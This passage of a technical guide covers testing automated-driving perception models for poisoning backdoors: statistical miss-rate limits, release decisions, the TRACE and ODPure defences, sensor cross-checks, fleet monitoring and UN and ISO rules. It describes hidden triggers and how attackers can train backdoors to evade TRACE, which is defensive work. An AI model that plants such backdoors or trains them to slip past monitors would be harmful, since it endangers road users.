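For a single trigger, 60 pairs without a loss give a limit of 4.9%. The claim covers 12 triggers at once, so each limit has to hold with more confidence, which raises it to 1 − (0.05/12)^(1/60) ≈ 8.7%, or about 9%.

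The UN rules require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, who certainly misses fewer than one in eleven people with umbrellas. A claim that allows for that miss rate is therefore useful only for ruling out strong backdoors. Ordinary driving statistics are little help in detecting weaker ones, because they include hardly any triggers.

The safety case also shouldn't multiply the miss rates of several checks, because some kinds of backdoor may get past all of them.

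The person who accepts the gaps needs the authority to stop the release, and shouldn't be the tester or a manager whose deadline depends on the result. An expiry date on that acceptance makes sense because a gap that is tolerable in 50 test cars may not be tolerable in 50,000.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), doesn't give a figure to replace the 9%. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. It instead offers principles for making a project-specific argument, and leaves hazard analysis to other standards. A company that follows it still has to choose and defend its own limits.

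### The release decision

The company should agree on what to do about each kind of result before testing starts. Otherwise a team with a release date will be tempted to explain an alarm away.

| Result | Example | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed trigger | A real yellow triangle hides the pedestrian in 40 of 60 scenes, the control object in 2 | Block | Retrain from trusted data, repeat all checks, and examine other models from the same supplier |
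| Unexplained alarm | The raw predictions contain far too few pedestrians, and those of reference detectors don't | Hold and investigate | Run targeted tests for a fixed time, such as four weeks; if the cause is still unknown, retrain from trusted data |
| Conflicting checks | The raw predictions look suspicious, but a trigger search finds nothing | Hold and investigate | Find out whether both checks could have detected the same backdoor |
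| Clean result, important evidence missing | The supplier delivers neither weights nor training data | Restrict use | Obtain the missing material or add independent protection |
| Clean result, planned evidence complete | No check raises an alarm | Release with monitoring | Record the gaps and repeat the checks after changes |

Retraining from trusted data means starting with new weights and a trusted backbone, because further training of the old weights may not remove the backdoor.

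An alarm justifies delaying release, since even the 14% chance of a backdoor from the earlier example is far too high for a model that determines when a car brakes. But most alarms are false if backdoors are rare, so an alarm alone doesn't justify accusing the supplier.

A majority vote is a bad way to settle conflicting checks, because three scans for small patches will all miss a trigger such as a person holding an umbrella. In the table's example, the results may not conflict, since the trigger search covers only patches. They would conflict if one team found that a printed patch hides pedestrians from the model and another found that it doesn't. The teams should then swap recordings and compare their set-ups, starting with distance and lighting.

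When a company restricts a model's use, the restriction has to prevent harm even if the trigger appears. Keeping the cars off the road in rain would do little against a backdoor triggered by an umbrella, because an attacker can open an umbrella in sunshine. Using the model only on a fenced site without pedestrians would work, and so might a speed limit low enough for a separate LiDAR system to stop the car in time.

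### Repeating checks after a change

*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that the UN framework assumes the driving software doesn't learn in the car in ways that change how it drives. The model should therefore change only when somebody installs a new version, so the company can plan which checks to repeat.

| Change | Checks to repeat | Reason |
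|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | All of them; for data with unchanged hashes, the old data checks still count | New data may be poisoned, and the weights are different |
| Compression | Known triggers, trigger search and audits of the compressed model | Rounding or removing weights can change the model's response to a trigger |
| Over-the-air update with new weights | The same as for retraining or compression, plus a hash check in the car | The installed file must be the one that the testers examined |
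| Over-the-air update of the tracker or planner | Hash of the perception model; closed-loop trigger tests | The same detection error may have a different effect on driving |
| New camera, lens or image resizing | Known triggers with real objects; review of the resized images | The trigger looks different to the model |
| New confidence limit or NMS setting | Known triggers, recalculated from saved raw predictions | Boxes near the limit appear or disappear |
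| Newly published attack | A test for the new row in the coverage table | The model is the same, but the list of triggers is out of date |

Compression is easy to overlook because developers often do it last, to make the model fit the car's processor. If the testers examined only the uncompressed model, they did not test the one that runs in the car.

Most perception tests take little time to repeat. Twelve triggers with 60 pairs each make 1,440 recordings. At 100 frames per recording and 50 frames a second, a new version of the model can process them all in 48 minutes. The recordings remain valid as long as the sensors stay the same, but they have to stay out of the training data because a detector that has trained on these scenes may pass the test and still fail in others.

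### TRACE

A run-time check can look for signs of a trigger in each camera image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, describe such a method, called TRACE. It needs only the detector's outputs, a set of background pictures and some reference images, and it combines two signals:

- **Stable confidence.** The program faintly blends 30 other backgrounds into the image, one at a time, and records how the confidence of each detected object changes. For real objects it fluctuates, because detectors rely partly on the surroundings. For a phantom object that a trigger has created, it hardly changes.
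- **Blind spots.** A hidden object has no confidence to measure. The program therefore pastes an object that detectors recognise almost anywhere, such as a stop sign, into different parts of the image, in 50 rounds. Close to a trigger that hides objects, the detector misses the stop sign too. If the sign covers the trigger, hidden objects can reappear.

Real stop signs also have unusually stable confidence, so TRACE compares suspicious objects with reference pictures of their class and ignores those that match.

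Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE against seven attacks on three detectors. On MS-COCO, its mean AUROC was 0.90 for YOLOv5, 0.85 for Faster R-CNN and 0.82 for DETR, a transformer-based detector. An older method for detectors scored 0.63 to 0.66. TRACE did worst against an attack that makes objects disappear when ordinary things appear together, scoring 0.75 to 0.82. This attack is the most similar to the pedestrian with the umbrella.

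The published scores don't include a false-alarm rate, but they allow a rough estimate. For YOLOv5 on MS-COCO, the mean F1 score, which combines missed triggers and false alarms, was 0.877. If half of the test images were triggered and both kinds of error were equally common, TRACE raised a false alarm on about 12% of clean images. At that rate, a camera that delivers ten frames a second would produce about 4,400 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several alarms in a row would be of limited help, because consecutive frames tend to cause the same error.

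The delay is also a problem. Thirty backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasting require about 80 extra runs of the detector for each image. These take 1.6 seconds if run one after the other at 20 milliseconds each, and a car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres in that time. More processors would shorten the delay, but the car has to check images from several cameras.

Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who know about TRACE and train the model to avoid detection. For an attack that hides objects, TRACE's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58 as they gave evasion more weight in training, while the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 89% to 75%. A backdoor that still hides three out of four objects, and that TRACE detects little better than chance, would be a good result for an attacker, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that evasion makes the attack much less effective.

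TRACE is therefore better suited to reviewing recordings than to controlling the brakes. After an unexplained near miss, a company could run it on the few hundred frames before the event, and neither the delay nor a few dozen false alarms would matter much.

### ODPure

Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, try to remove the trigger's effect instead of raising an alarm. Their method, published in September 2026, also works without access to the weights:

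1. Make 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths each.
2. Repair each copy with an image-restoration model, a network that fills in lost detail.
3. Run the detector on all 45 repaired copies.
4. Group similar boxes of the same class, discard groups that are too small (the minimum size was set to 10), and keep the most confident box from each remaining group.

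ODPure is based on the idea that real objects remain detectable after most kinds of image damage, while a trigger stops working after some of them. Zeng and colleagues tested it on two detectors and two sets of everyday photographs with triggers edited into them. The table shows the range of attack success rates before and after ODPure.

| Trigger | Wrong label | Disappearance | Phantom object |
|---|---|---|---|
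| Chessboard pattern | 88–95% → 2–17% | 69–100% → 19–28% | 65–100% → 0% |
| Poké Ball sticker | 91–96% → 20–46% | 58–100% → 18–35% | 97–100% → 7–29% |
| Plain white patch | 82–95% → 53–73% | 50–96% → 24–56% | 74–93% → 37–57% |

ODPure works very well against phantom objects caused by the chessboard trigger, but attacks that use a white patch, a very simple trigger, often still succeed. Zeng and colleagues write that ODPure cuts the success rate of such patches by over 60%, but their detailed results show relative reductions of only 22% to 56%.

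For driving, the disappearance column matters most. Even with the chessboard, about 20–25% of objects stayed hidden. ODPure preserved ordinary detection well in most tests. With the chessboard, mAP after repair was at most about three points below the clean score, and sometimes above it. Still, a restoration model that fills in detail could conceivably erase a small, distant pedestrian, and this wouldn't show up in an average over everyday photographs.

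ODPure raises no alarms, so it has no false-alarm rate. A company could add an alarm that flags every image in which the normal and repaired outputs differ, but it would first have to measure how often they differ on clean driving recordings.

The method takes about 15 seconds per image on one NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics processor. A car at 50 km/h covers 208 metres in that time. The restoration step accounts for nearly all of the delay, but without it the disappearance attack on YOLOv5 still succeeded 88% to 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues hope to make restoration about ten times faster, but 1.5 seconds would still be too slow for emergency braking.

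They suggest using the current version for offline audits and checks in the cloud. Even there, a company has to choose carefully which images to check. Six cameras at ten frames a second produce 216,000 images an hour, and checking them all would keep one such processor busy for over five weeks.

### Agreement between independent sensors

Comparing two sensors is much faster. If the camera detector detects nothing on the road but a separate LiDAR system measures a person-sized object in the car's path, the car can slow down without knowing which is wrong.

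Suppose the camera system normally misses 1% of pedestrians and the LiDAR system misses 2%. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.02% of cases. If a trigger makes the camera system miss 90%, both miss 1.8%, which is 90 times the normal rate but still far below 90%. If the trigger affects both systems in the same way, comparing their outputs hardly helps.

There are several ways to lose this independence:

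- One network fuses camera and LiDAR data, and the car treats its outputs as two opinions. An attacker may need to alter only the camera images to corrupt such a network.
- Both detectors learned from the same labels. A driving dataset may store one 3D box per object and use it for both sensors, so deleting a pedestrian's box removes the pedestrian from both training sets.
- One detector produced the training labels for the other and passed on its blind spots.
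- The trigger is a real object that affects both sensors, such as a large reflective board.

A simple geometric rule for the LiDAR, such as "brake for any solid object over 50 centimetres tall in the car's path", avoids the second and third problems because nobody trains it. It also makes the car brake for some harmless objects, such as a large cardboard box. It can't replace the camera for reading signs or lane markings, though a stored map can partly check those readings.

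The car also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. Braking whenever either sensor reports an obstacle protects against one sensor missing a real obstacle, but it also lets a phantom object in one sensor stop the car. If the car brakes only when both agree, it won't brake for a real obstacle that one sensor misses. A reasonable compromise is to slow down gently when one sensor reports an obstacle, and brake hard if the other confirms it or the obstacle gets too close. If the car waits half a second to filter out brief disagreements, it travels 7 metres in that time at 50 km/h.

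Testers can measure independence directly by running the known-trigger tests on both systems at once. If the camera system misses the pedestrian in 54 of 60 triggered approaches and the LiDAR system in 1, comparing the two systems is useful, at least for that trigger. If the LiDAR system also misses the pedestrian in 50, the safety case shouldn't count it as separate protection. Testers can't judge this from failures on clean inputs, because two systems may fail independently in ordinary traffic but together when the trigger appears.

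### Patterns across the fleet

Many disagreements between sensors at the same place may indicate a trigger, because an object that an attacker leaves at a junction affects every car that passes. A single disagreement usually means little.

Suppose the sensors normally disagree about a pedestrian in one of 10,000 passes of a crossing. At one crossing they disagree in 6 of 200 passes, where the expected number is 0.02. Even if the company monitors 100,000 crossings, the chance of at least one result this extreme is only about 1 in 100 million, assuming that passes are independent and all crossings have the same normal rate. In reality, rates differ between crossings, and the cause may be a new poster with a picture of a person, or roadworks, rather than a backdoor. Whatever the cause, the company can route cars around the crossing or slow them down there while somebody looks at the recordings.

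For this to work, the cars have to save sensor data from before and after each disagreement, together with the raw predictions and the model version. The company can also use these recordings to reconstruct the trigger after an incident.

If the company confirms a trigger in a model already on the road, it should block that model as it would before a release. Sandhu and colleagues report that the UN framework requires a way to switch off automated driving remotely and keep it off until somebody authorises it again. The company should decide beforehand who may use this switch and where the cars will stop. A single run-time alarm shouldn't stop the whole fleet, because an attacker could then stop it with a sticker that only looks suspicious.

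### What the rules ask

Four documents are particularly relevant:

| Document | Status on 5 December 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Published; voluntary | Safety of AI in road vehicles |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force | Approval of vehicles with regard to cybersecurity and its management |
| GTR 26 | Adopted on 24 June 2026; each country decides how to put it into its own law | Automated driving |
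| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Open to objections until 30 January 2027 | Approval of vehicles with automated driving |

Sandhu and colleagues describe both GTR 26 and Regulation 185 as adopted on 24 June, the day the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted on them. But Regulation 185 was still a draft when the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the members object, and would enter into force that same day.

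NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, explains that countries are expected to start the process of incorporating a regulation such as GTR 26, and must give notice if they conclude that they can't. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

According to Sandhu and colleagues, the UN framework requires an audited safety management system, a safety case, cybersecurity controls throughout the vehicle's life, and processes for software updates. Manufacturers must also report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. A company that relies on simulated triggers should therefore be ready to show that its simulator represents triggers well.

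The rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to the meeting report in *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A company should therefore expect to justify its own choice of backdoor tests.

If the safety case claims that a rule requires tests for poisoning or backdoors, it should quote the clause that creates the duty. The word "cybersecurity" may or may not cover poisoned training data, and a heading such as "Dataset safety analysis" in ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't settle the question. Complying with a management rule is evidence about how a company works, but it doesn't show whether a particular model overlooks people under umbrellas.

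The wording of the guidance could also affect what companies have to report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" in the list of reportable incidents with "Any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU". (An ECU is an electronic control unit in the car.) The new wording seems broader, since a company can identify a threat before anyone has exploited it. It would be best to agree with the authority, before an incident, on whether a backdoor in a perception model counts as such a threat.

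The guidance is due for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and a new working group on the next phase of the rules meets for the first time on 7 December 2026. In October, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover data, model development, testing and changes, so that each model update would not need re-approval. Even if regulators accept the proposal, the company would have to repeat its backdoor tests after each update, because the new weights may behave differently.

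A British discussion paper considers approving automated driving systems separately from the vehicle, which could let suppliers obtain their own approval. The paper lists withheld information as a possible difficulty. A carmaker with only black-box access would have to rely on the supplier's evidence for weight audits and trigger searches.

Japan has asked regulators to consider systems in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. It is concerned that these systems are hard to inspect and that their behaviour may be hard to reproduce after an accident. Such systems would also make several backdoor checks harder to apply. If the model outputs only a path, testers have no list of objects to check for a missing pedestrian, so they would have to measure whether the trigger changes the path.
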